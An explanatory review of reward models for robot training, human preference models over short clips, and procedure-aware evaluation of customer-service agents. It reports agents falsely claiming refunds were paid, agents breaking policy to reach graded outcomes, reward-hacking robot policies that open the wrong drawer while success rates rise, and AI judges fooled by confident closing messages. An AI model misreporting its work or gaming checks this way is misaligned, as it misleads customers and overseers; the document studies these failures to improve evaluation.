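Training robots requires many judgments. Vision-language models can supply them, and designers differ in how much of each attempt they show the model.

In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), a vision-language model compares pairs of still images. It first describes how well each image achieves the goal, then uses that description to choose the better one. The rest works like RLHF, except that the model's choices replace people's. *RL-VLM-F* states that it is for tasks in which a judge can recognise success from an image or a sequence of images.

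TOPReward instead uses the whole video. It prompts an existing vision-language model to judge whether the robot has completed the task, and uses the probability the model gives to "true" as the reward. This needs no extra training on robot data.

RoboReward (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) also receives the whole video, but returns one score from 1 to 5 for the entire attempt. Training it required examples of failure, which are scarce in robot data sets because most recordings show experts succeeding. The researchers therefore made failures out of successes. They changed the instruction paired with a video, so that a robot that had correctly picked up an apple appeared to have picked up the wrong object. They also cut videos short, so that the robot seemed to have stopped partway.

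RoboReward receives the full recording, but its prompt, reproduced in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), tells it to "judge only the final state without time limits". A score of 5 means that the final state meets every requirement. A robot that drops a cup, picks it up and puts it on the shelf should therefore get full marks, as should one that spills water and wipes it away. Earlier frames may help the model interpret the last one, for example if the robot's gripper is hiding the cup, but the verdict is still a snapshot judgment because it concerns only the final state.

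In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Robometer, on more than a million recordings of robots and people. Given eight frames from a recording, it estimates after each one how much of the task is complete and the probability that the robot has succeeded. It can also compare two recordings and choose the one in which the task is done better.

Its training on progress could easily have taught it the wrong thing. In a successful demonstration, Liang and colleagues label progress by time, so a frame halfway through gets 0.5. A model could match those labels by estimating how late each frame comes, without understanding the task. Their remedy is to rewind some of the videos:

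1. Take a successful recording and choose three moments in it, t₁, t₂ and t₃, in that order.
2. Make a good example by playing the recording from t₁ to t₃.
3. Make a bad example by playing it from t₁ to t₃ and then backwards to t₂.
4. Train the model to prefer the good example, and to give falling progress scores as the bad one runs backwards.

If the original shows a robot lifting a cup onto a shelf, the rewound version shows the cup going up and coming down again, so a later frame doesn't always show more progress. Leaving the rewound videos out of training reduced performance more than leaving out either of the other kinds of comparison. On scenes new to the model, its agreement with the correct ranking of attempts fell from 0.64 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average difference between its scores for successful and failed attempts fell from 0.32 to 0.15.

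In one recording that Liang and colleagues examined, a robot carries a marker towards a pen holder and drops it. Robometer's estimate rises as the marker approaches and falls sharply after the drop, while RoboReward's stays high. Rewinding teaches a model about only some kinds of history, because each frame in a rewound video keeps its original progress label, however the robot got there. The model learns to detect that a cup has come back down, but not that a robot spilled and wiped up some water on the way to a perfect result.

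Liang and colleagues also compared judgments from final frames with judgments from full videos. They used the *RL-VLM-F* method with GPT-5 mini as the judge for the final frames, and Robometer for the videos. Each judge had to choose the better attempt in pairs from six data sets, with 500 pairs sampled from each set.

| Difference between the two attempts | GPT-5 mini, final frames | Robometer, full videos |
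|---|---|---|
| How well the robot did the task | 55.5% | 82.5% |
| Which task the robot did | 65.1% | 97.6% |

GPT-5 mini, which saw only final frames, did little better than chance at judging the quality of attempts. That is consistent with a last image leaving out a great deal, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing only the final frame, because the two judges are different models and Robometer had trained on pairs of both kinds. A final image often shows which task a robot has done, so if missing frames were the only problem, GPT-5 mini should have done much better in the second row. A cleaner test would give the same model the last frame and then the full video, as Rahman does with questions about ordinary clips.

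### The wrong drawer

A judge that sees the full video can still misjudge it. Liang and colleagues used reward models to train a real robot to take a bowl from a dish rack and put it on the table. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer but only to 55% with RoboReward, which often gave full marks when the robot had done something else, such as picking up the wrong object. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) then found in *CRITICHACK* that Robometer can also make this mistake, and that a rising success rate can hide it.

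In Luo and colleagues' main experiment, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already slightly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up open by at least 54 mm. If it doesn't, and the robot has pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, they call the attempt a wrong-object failure. They measure both drawers directly from the simulator. Robometer receives only the instruction and eight frames, spaced evenly from the start of the attempt to the end.

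The robot's policy had learned from demonstrations and initially succeeded in 17.2% of attempts. Luo and colleagues trained it further using Robometer's estimated probability of success as the reward. Averaged over five training runs, success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-object failures rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. With the simulator's measurement of the middle drawer as the reward instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6. Training with RoboReward had the same problem as training with Robometer, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6.

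Somebody following the success rate would have thought that training with Robometer was going well. Testing the reward model beforehand might not have helped either. Lee and colleagues had found that more accurate reward models generally lead to better-trained robots, and Robometer looked accurate, with an AUROC of 0.850 on the untrained robot's attempts. AUROC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. A judge that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUROC of 1.

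That figure combines two very different results. Robometer scored 0.914 when comparing successes with ordinary failures, in which the robot usually achieved little. Against wrong-object failures it scored only 0.539, barely better than guessing. Since wrong-object failures made up 17% of all failures, they had little influence on the total:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

Training gives those rare failures much more influence. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard formula for a policy that maximises its reward while paying a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If π₀(τ) is the original probability of a run τ, and r(τ) is its reward, the best new policy is

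π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) e^(r(τ)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Runs with high rewards become more likely at the expense of runs with low ones. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all runs. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average for all attempts was 0.32. Both types were far above average, so both became more common, even though Robometer slightly preferred the successes.

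The individual attempts follow this pattern. Luo and colleagues repeated the training from a different starting policy and compared the robot's behavior before and after training in the same simulated situations. Across five training runs, 302 ordinary failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

Luo and colleagues also tested how the instruction affected Robometer's scores by rescoring the same recordings with different wording. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, Robometer scored almost every attempt near zero, so it was not ignoring the instruction. It detected that the robot should be opening a drawer, but not which drawer. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle drawer (0.75 on average) than to failed attempts that had opened the top one (0.60).

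One clear image of the cabinet would settle whether the middle drawer is open at the end, because that is a property of the final state. Robometer had eight frames covering the whole attempt but misread what they showed, so adding more would not have helped. This is a different problem from the one the sufficiency condition describes.

The formula also suggests a way to detect the problem before training. A developer can run the untrained policy once, label the outcomes and check the reward model's scores for them. On the drawer task, the warning sign is that wrong-object failures have a higher average score than attempts overall. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. The untrained robot chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the red cube, and the relevant comparison was between the scores for those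 two outcomes.

The check predicted correctly in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one arrangement of the cubes, it predicted that Robometer would encourage the robot to stack the decoy, and the rate of decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, it predicted no such increase, and decoy stacks disappeared. The check needs 120 to 512 labelled attempts, while each training run uses 5,040 attempts. However, someone must first think of the wrong-object failure as a separate category.

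### Putting the other drawers back

To repair the reward, Luo and colleagues changed the images and left Robometer unchanged. After each simulated attempt, they put every object not named in the instruction back in its starting position, rendered the eight frames again, and gave the new frames to Robometer. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new frames showed its arm moving but the drawer staying closed, so the attempt no longer looked like progress.

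The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. Luo and colleagues then trained policies on these scores and tested policies from each kind of training on a real robot arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. The table gives the percentage of attempts with each outcome. Each real-robot row covers 120 trials.

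| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Measured opening of the middle drawer | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer with re-rendered frames | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

The re-rendered reward did about as well as measuring the drawer directly. There were fewer trials on the real robot, and the estimates are rougher. The rate of wrong-object failures there was 14.2 points higher with Robometer than with the direct measurement, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. Even so, all three policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often than any other policy.

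Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not solve the problem, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than 1 mm, made the robot worse. The starting policy succeeded in 88 of 512 attempts, but it moved another drawer by more than 1 mm in 85 of those successes. Training under the rule reduced the number of successes to 25.

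Re-rendering has a drawback for tasks where the robot must avoid disturbing other objects. If a robot opens the correct drawer but knocks over a glass that the instruction never mentioned, the new frames show the glass standing. The method removes a misleading sign of success by hiding what happened to other objects, so a developer who cares about those objects needs to check the original run separately. It also requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, which is why Luo and colleagues trained in simulation and used the real robot only for testing.

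*D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, changing how the judge reads the recording. It found that vision-language models often report progress in failed attempts because the instruction leads them to expect success. In one test, GPT-5.3 was given a video of a robot folding a shirt and told that the robot was unfolding it. The model wrote a program that based rewards on how much the picture changed between frames, so any movement counted as progress. TOPReward had a related problem on a real robot, giving high rewards whether the robot picked up an ice cream cone or a banana.

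Their method, D&A (for "describe and assess"), uses two separate model calls. In the first, the model describes what the robot does without seeing the instruction. In the second, it receives the instruction and the description, writes down what success would look like, and scores each moment against that standard. With GPT-6 Astra as the model, D&A achieved the best results on all three robot benchmarks that Memmel and colleagues used, ahead of both Robometer and RoboReward.

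A describer that hasn't seen the instruction may not know which details matter. If it writes only that the robot opened a drawer, the assessor cannot tell whether it was the right one. Memmel and colleagues therefore give the describer a list of objects in the scene, both relevant and irrelevant, at the level of detail the instruction requires. The assessor still works only from the written description, so it cannot recover anything the describer leaves out.

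## What people compare when they watch short clips

Robometer and RoboReward score recordings of whole attempts, but the people who trained agents for Christiano and colleagues compared two clips at a time, each lasting one to two seconds. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The two clips generally began from different states, so a viewer might have to compare a robot in mid-stride with one that was already falling.

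### Clips and single frames

Christiano and colleagues report that people compared clips nearly as fast as single states, and that the clip comparisons were much more useful. They tested the usefulness of clips with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much it contributes. Replacing the clips with single frames on the simulated robot tasks made a large difference to performance. The researchers concluded that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results with single frames, but they didn't estimate how many. A program supplied the answers in this test by comparing the true rewards. The test therefore shows that a reward model learns more from a pair of clips than from a pair of frames, but not that people judge clips more accurately.

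The researchers found that viewers needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips. With longer clips, viewing time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which this proportional growth had begun. That length may have been too short for some tasks. Agents trained on human answers never got past the first level of the video game Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of it are confusing.

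### Adding up the reward in a clip

To learn from these answers, a reward model needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues assumed that every moment of a clip has some reward for the viewer, and that the viewer tends to choose the clip with the larger total. This total is the clip's partial return, Σr. The probability that a viewer prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

P = e^(Σr₁) / (e^(Σr₁) + e^(Σr₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Σr₁ − Σr₂))).

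Equal totals give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 4 about 0.98. Training adjusts the rewards until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues also allowed a 10% chance that a viewer answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. The formula is still common. For example, *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train robot arms.

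### Where a clip starts and where it leads

Partial return doesn't account for the situation at the start of a clip or what is likely to happen after it ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate this with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. The first clip ends just before a bad crash. In the second, the car is about to crash when the clip begins, but escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward, so the first clip has the higher partial return. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second.

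They propose that people respond instead to regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V*(s) be the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from state s onwards. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip that starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_T is

regret = V*(s₀) − (Σr + V*(s_T)).

The first term is the most reward that the agent could have collected from the start of the clip. The bracket contains what it did collect, plus the most it can still collect afterwards. A clip with no mistakes has a regret of 0, and every mistake adds to it. The preference formula stays the same except that lower regret is better:

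P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(regret₂ − regret₁))).

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and gets a reward of −1 for every step. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away.

| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start, V*(s₀) | −5 | −5 |
| Partial return, Σr | −2 | −2 |
| Value at the end, V*(s_T) | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

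The partial returns are equal, so the first formula gives each clip a probability of 0.5. The regrets are 0 and 4, so the second formula gives the clip that approaches the goal a probability of about 0.98. The regret of 4 consists of two wasted steps and the two steps needed to undo them.

A viewer who knows where the goal is can see the difference between these clips. The problem is in the formula, which assumes the viewer's answer depends only on the rewards inside the clip.

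When outcomes depend partly on chance, Knox and colleagues measure regret by comparing an action's average outcome with that of the best action available at the time. Buying a lottery ticket therefore has positive regret even if the ticket wins.

### Goals that comparisons cannot reveal

Even if people did choose by partial return and compared every possible pair of clips, we might not be able to tell from their answers what they wanted. The simplest case is when each clip is a single step long.

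Suppose an agent can finish a task either in one step that costs $10 or in two steps that cost $1 each. The two-step route is better because it costs $2 in total. If its steps cost $6 each, it costs $12 and the single step is better. But a viewer who compares steps one at a time gives the same answer in both cases, preferring a step on the two-step route because $1 and $6 are both less than $10. This is a simplified version of a proof by Knox and colleagues, who show how to build a similar example for clips of any fixed length.

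The example assumes that viewers never make mistakes. If they instead make more mistakes when two steps are close in value, their error rate shows how large the difference is, and a learner with enough data can tell a cost of 1 from a cost of 6.

Mistakes don't help with another problem, which arises when runs can vary in length. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, because both totals rise equally, but it can reverse the agent's aim. If the reward for each step is -1, the agent should reach the goal quickly, but if it is +1, the agent should never reach it. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length runs from their experiments for a different reason. Ending a run when a robot fell over, for instance, would have given the agent information about the task that hadn't come from people.

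One-step clips also contain no information about the discount factor γ, because a single step has no later rewards to discount. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known uses of RLHF, which train language models, compare one-step segments.

They prove that choices based on regret avoid all these problems. Clips with zero regret rank above all others, and together they show which actions are best in each state. The proof assumes that people compare every possible pair of clips and can recognise the best behaviour. The second assumption is doubtful for tasks the viewer knows little about.

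### Which rule fits people's answers

To find out how people choose between clips, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. The participants learned a game in which a van makes deliveries on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep. Each move costs $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, while coins add $1 and roadblocks subtract $1. After driving the van themselves, participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed the data of people who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

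The researchers used cross-entropy loss, where lower is better, to measure how well each rule predicted people's answers. Guessing scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57, which is roughly equivalent to giving people's actual answers probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret fits better than partial return, but neither rule predicts individual answers well. Part of the reason may be that the researchers designed the game so that bad moves were easy to spot and the best route was hard to work out.

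A more direct test compared pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more from start to end, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

When the researchers trained reward models on large sets of these preferences, both the regret rule and the partial-return rule led to nearly optimal driving. With small sets, the regret rule did so more often. The researchers had also collected a second batch of comparisons only to help the partial-return rule. Without that batch, the partial-return rule led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

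### Guessing what happens next

Regret assumes that viewers know what the best behaviour would be. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, assume only that viewers have some expectation of what will follow, which may be wrong. Their score for a clip is

bootstrapped return = Σr + V(s_T),

where V(s_T) is the viewer's own forecast of the reward still to come after the clip's last state.

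In one example, a robot on a grid has to reach treasure quickly, and each step carries a penalty of 1. One clip shows the robot taking a single step to the left edge, and the other shows two steps along another route. A viewer who believes the left edge is a dead end may prefer the second clip despite its larger penalty. A viewer who believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right near the treasure, will prefer the first.

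Suppose the second viewer is mistaken. A learner that has the real layout and interprets the choice as regret treats the viewer as knowing the layout too, so it infers that the viewer wants the robot at the left edge for its own sake. A learner that uses bootstrapped return can attribute the choice to a mistaken forecast and still recover the real goal. In the same way, it could learn that a chess player who likes clips of captured queens cares only about winning.

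Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation of goals from beliefs works if the learner has a complete set of choices and certain assumptions hold. One assumption is that viewers expect the events in a clip to affect the future only temporarily. This is reasonable for a robot that can walk back to where it was, but not for an assistant that deletes a budget file with no backup.

Marklund and Van Roy cite Christiano and colleagues as evidence that people do make forecasts, because their reward models gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a reward. This is weak evidence, because a program that counted only the reward inside each clip had answered the 1,400 comparisons used to train those models. Christiano and colleagues describe a better example from the racing game Enduro. An agent making random moves rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns reward to learn from. Human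 viewers gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and agents trained on their answers did better than agents trained on the game's own score.

Bootstrapped return and regret can disagree when clips start in different places. Suppose one robot starts two steps from its goal and walks two steps away, while another starts ten steps from its goal and walks two steps closer. With accurate forecasts, the bootstrapped returns are −2 − 4 = −6 for the first robot and −2 − 8 = −10 for the second, which favours the first, even though it walked away from its goal. The regrets are 4 and 0, which favours the second. A viewer asked only which clip is better could reasonably choose either.

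### Changing the question

Researchers can also try to change how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the delivery game again and taught every participant the same rewards. They then tried to move people's answers towards either partial return or regret.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
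|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the partial return or regret of each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people on one game and tested them on another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed the wording of the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear effect |

In the wording experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and its choices moved slightly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no statistically significant effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that send the van to a random exit, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up as well as the reward along the way. The question produced a significant shift towards regret instead. With nine or ten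 people per group, these experiments could easily have missed small effects.

People may have moved less towards regret because they were already close to it. In the experiment with two games, regret fitted the answers of people with no special training better than partial return fitted the answers of people trained in it. The regret training was also tiring, and participants who received it reported more trouble concentrating.

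Training people to follow a formula doesn't fix the formula's faults. Participants trained to use partial return on a single game did use it, but reward models trained on their answers led to good driving less often than those trained on the control group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's failure to identify the reward.

### How long a clip should be

If viewers add a forecast to what they see, a longer clip leaves less to the forecast. But it also means that they judge fewer clips in the same time. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, express this trade-off as a limit on the error in estimating how good a policy is. Their viewer forecasts how the agent would continue if it kept behaving in the same way, and the forecast may be wrong by up to ν. With clips of L steps, N steps of viewing in total and rewards between 0 and 1, the error is, with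 probability 1 − δ, no more than

(1 / (1 − γ)) √(L ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) ν.

The first term grows with L because longer clips mean a smaller sample. The second shrinks with L because the forecast starts later and so counts for less. For example, if γ is 0.9, ν is 1, δ is 0.05 and N is 100,000, the limit is 1.06 for clips of one step, 0.38 for 30 steps and 0.61 for 100 steps. The best length is 29 steps, or 41 if people can watch ten times as much.

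Assmus and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a simulated running robot. The more steps the judge could view, the longer the best clips were. But the judge was a program whose forecast used the actual rewards from the rest of the run, and nobody knows how large ν is for people. The formula also measures effort in steps viewed, but Christiano and colleagues found that people take a while to understand even very short clips. This is a reason to use somewhat longer clips than the formula gives.

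The right length also depends on what the viewer has to judge. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked eight people to rate clips of simulated robots one at a time. One robot, Hopper, has a single leg and must hop forward without falling. The instructions ranked several hops highest, followed by one hop, standing briefly before a fall, and an immediate fall. A clip that ends after the first hop can't show whether the robot hops again or falls over. The researchers considered 50 steps too short to judge Hopper, but they capped clips at 200 because much longer ones tend to make reward learning harder. They did not compare lengths experimentally. Clips also ended early if the robot fell, so a clip's length was a clue to its quality.

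Short segments are enough when the relevant property is visible in each one. Assmus and colleagues trained a language model to produce less toxic text by using a classifier to compare individual sentences. When they lengthened the model's outputs from 64 to 256 tokens, toxicity fell faster with their method but more slowly with two methods that compared whole outputs. An abusive sentence is usually recognisable by itself, unlike an unpermitted deletion.

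### Clips from different stages of a task

Two clips of suitable length may still be hard to compare if they come from different parts of a task. To open a window, for example, a robot must grasp the handle and then pull it. A viewer who sees one robot reaching for the handle and another pulling it has to compare two different skills. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) call this stage misalignment in *STAIR*.

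People watched pairs of 20-step clips from an expert policy's attempts to open a window and chose which clip was more beneficial for achieving the task. They tended to choose the one from later in the attempt. A forecast of what follows explains this preference, because the later clip ends closer to success. Partial return could also explain it if moments near the end are worth more to the viewer. Regret does not explain it, since an expert makes few mistakes at any stage. The wording of the question may also have contributed.

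Such an answer teaches the robot little, because if people always prefer pulling to reaching, comparing the two doesn't show how to do either one well. In a task with ten stages of equal size, only about one random pair in ten has both clips from the same stage. Luan and colleagues prove that when people's preference for certain stages is strong enough, the number of comparisons needed in the worst case grows with the square of the number of stages. If both clips always come from the same stage, it grows only in proportion to the number of stages.

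Their method, STAIR, does not need anyone to define the stages. It learns how easily the current policy gets from one state to another, and treats states as being in similar stages if the policy moves easily between them. It then selects pairs of clips that come from similar stages and that the reward model is uncertain about. The table compares its success rate at opening a door with that of PEBBLE, an earlier method that selected pairs by uncertainty alone.

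| Comparisons used | STAIR | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 93% |

A program answered all these comparisons using the task's true reward, so STAIR's advantage did not come from making the choice easier for people. STAIR also beat PEBBLE on walking and running tasks that have no obvious stages. Luan and colleagues suggest that it may help by introducing parts of a task gradually.

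Viewers who compare only similar stages can't express a view on whether a stage should have happened at all. Two clips of assistants deleting a budget file might show which one did it more carefully. To express a preference for keeping the file, a viewer would also need to see a clip of an assistant that left it alone.

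## Correct results reached by a forbidden procedure

Suppose a shop requires its agent to confirm that an order qualifies for a refund before paying one. The agent pays without checking, but the order happens to qualify, so the customer receives the right amount. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) count this as a corrupt success.

### Corrupt success, false success and honest mistakes

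An agent can also fail to pay the refund but tell the customer that it has paid. Advani (2026) calls this a false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. In one example, an airline agent reports refunding $686 to the customer's card, but the database has no record of the refund. A run can't be both a corrupt success and a false success, since only a corrupt success has the required end state.

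| Run | Correct refund in the database? | Eligibility checked first? | Agent reports success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corrupt success | Yes | No | Yes |
| False success | No | Yes or no | Yes |
| Honest failure | No | Yes or no | No |

Comparing the database with the agent's final message can reveal a false success, but not a corrupt one.

False success is common. Advani examined 9,876 runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by agents built on eight model families. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 ended with the agent claiming to have done what the customer wanted. Agents made this claim in 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that such checks may discourage false success, though one set of tasks isn't enough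 to establish the cause.

Language models that read these runs were bad at spotting false success. Advani tried five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with several sets of instructions, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple word-frequency classifier reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. Newer judges may do better, but a judge given the whole transcript can still rely mainly on the last message.

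Neither label depends on what the agent intended. An agent may skip the eligibility check because it misread the rules, and the result is still a corrupt success. To accuse the agent of cheating, a reviewer needs more evidence. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which examines how agents pass tests they should have failed, requires direct evidence of three things:

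- The agent bypassed or manipulated the evaluation, or misrepresented its work.
- It knowingly chose to do so, unless the act was deceptive in itself.
- This affected the grade, or the agent meant it to.

If any of these is missing, the pass is still unearned but does not count as a violation. A customer service transcript may also show that an agent broke a rule without showing whether the agent knew it was breaking one. Deliberate concealment makes the reviewer's job even harder.

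### Right answers with wrong working

Much of the earlier research on this problem concerned mathematics, where a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Outcome supervision trains a model on whether the final answer is correct, and process supervision on whether each step is. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that the two led to similar rates of wrong answers on primary-school problems. But among solutions with correct answers, at least 12.4% contained a faulty step when the model had trained only on final answers, compared with 3.8% for the paper's best process-based method. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to harder problems. A reward model trained on steps was better at choosing the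 best of many solutions than one trained on outcomes. On recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8%.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that rewarding final answers took models from poor scores to near the maximum within a year in competitions that mark only the answer, but that the same models still often wrote invalid proofs. They therefore trained a verifier to score whole proofs and used its scores as the reward for a model that writes them. The verifier had a similar problem, because it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The researchers trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real, which raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam,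 an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

Neither outcome supervision nor process supervision has replaced the other. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as reliable when the answer checker is trustworthy, but uninformative about which steps helped. Process rewards are more informative, but they come from learned models that can be biased and can be exploited by a system in training. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, still call reliable step labels a central bottleneck. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training on outcomes alone can also improve a model's ability to find faulty steps, but that in one of the models tested this ability declined later in training.

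These methods don't transfer easily to agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent is correct, so researchers estimate the action's value from how runs turn out. This estimate is bad at penalising corrupt success. If most runs that skip the eligibility check still end with the right refund, skipping it will get a high estimated value.

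### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

Cao and colleagues' Procedure-Aware Evaluation evaluates the procedure directly. They ran three models, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, as agents on the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5 was also the judge. For each run, it received the company's policy, the correct solution and the full transcript, and made four consistency checks.

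| Check | What the judge compares | A violation in the airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions and the policy | Mistral offered a $100 certificate to a customer who did not qualify |
| Policy faithfulness | The agent's account of the policy and the policy itself | Kimi told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation period that did not exist |
| Execution consistency | What the agent claims or promises to do and what it does | A customer agreed to a transfer to a human colleague, and the agent never made it |
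| Data faithfulness | The facts the agent reports and the results from its tools | Kimi gave 5 p.m. as the departure time of an 11 p.m. flight |

Two further checks cover whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Cao and colleagues score each of the six checks 0 or 1 and multiply the scores by τ-bench's own reward, a method they call gating, so one violation turns a success into a failure.

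In the table below, "all four" means the share of tasks in which all four attempts succeeded. All figures are percentages.

| Agent and tasks | Success, τ-bench | Success, gated | All four, τ-bench | All four, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79 | 58 | 58 | 24 |
| Kimi, shop | 61 | 27 | 31 | 4 |
| Mistral, shop | 68 | 16 | 46 | 3 |
| GPT-5, airline | 60 | 44 | 44 | 18 |
| Kimi, airline | 48 | 30 | 28 | 6 |
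| Mistral, airline | 40 | 9 | 18 | 2 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes that τ-bench reported were corrupt. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, and Mistral's airline runs had the highest. Gating also changed the ranking in the shop tasks. Mistral scored 68% to Kimi's 61% before gating, but 16% to Kimi's 27% after it. Reliability over four attempts dropped especially far, because one violation in any attempt disqualifies the task. No agent completed more than 24% of tasks without a violation in all four attempts.

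In one airline run, Kimi reached the required end state partly because it broke a rule. A customer changing to a cheaper flight asked for the refund to go to a travel certificate. The booking system rejected the certificate, and Kimi switched to the customer's gift card without asking, although the policy required explicit confirmation. The prepared goal state happened to specify the gift card, so the run received full marks. This was also the run in which Kimi gave the wrong departure time, which could have left the customer waiting at the airport for six hours.

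GPT-5 made a less visible error with a customer who falsely claimed to be a Gold member. It looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", then described her as a Gold member in a note transferring the case to a human colleague. The automatic check required only that the agent look up the profile and leave the database unchanged. But the colleague might have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

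### How far to trust the figures

The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the agents, and it gave itself the best results. Cao and colleagues checked 150 randomly chosen errors that it had reported and confirmed 134. They checked a further 238 by comparing the agent's actions with those the task required, and confirmed about 90%. They also reviewed all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had marked as corrupt successes and agreed with it on 93.8% to 95.2% of them, depending on the agent.

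These checks all started from errors that GPT-5 had reported, so they measure its false alarms, not the violations it missed. If GPT-5 tends to overlook the kinds of mistake it makes itself, its measured rate of corrupt success would be too low, and these checks would not reveal it. A better test would have people or a judge from another company review a sample of the runs that passed. This problem is less likely to affect the change in ranking between Mistral and Kimi, since neither was the judge.

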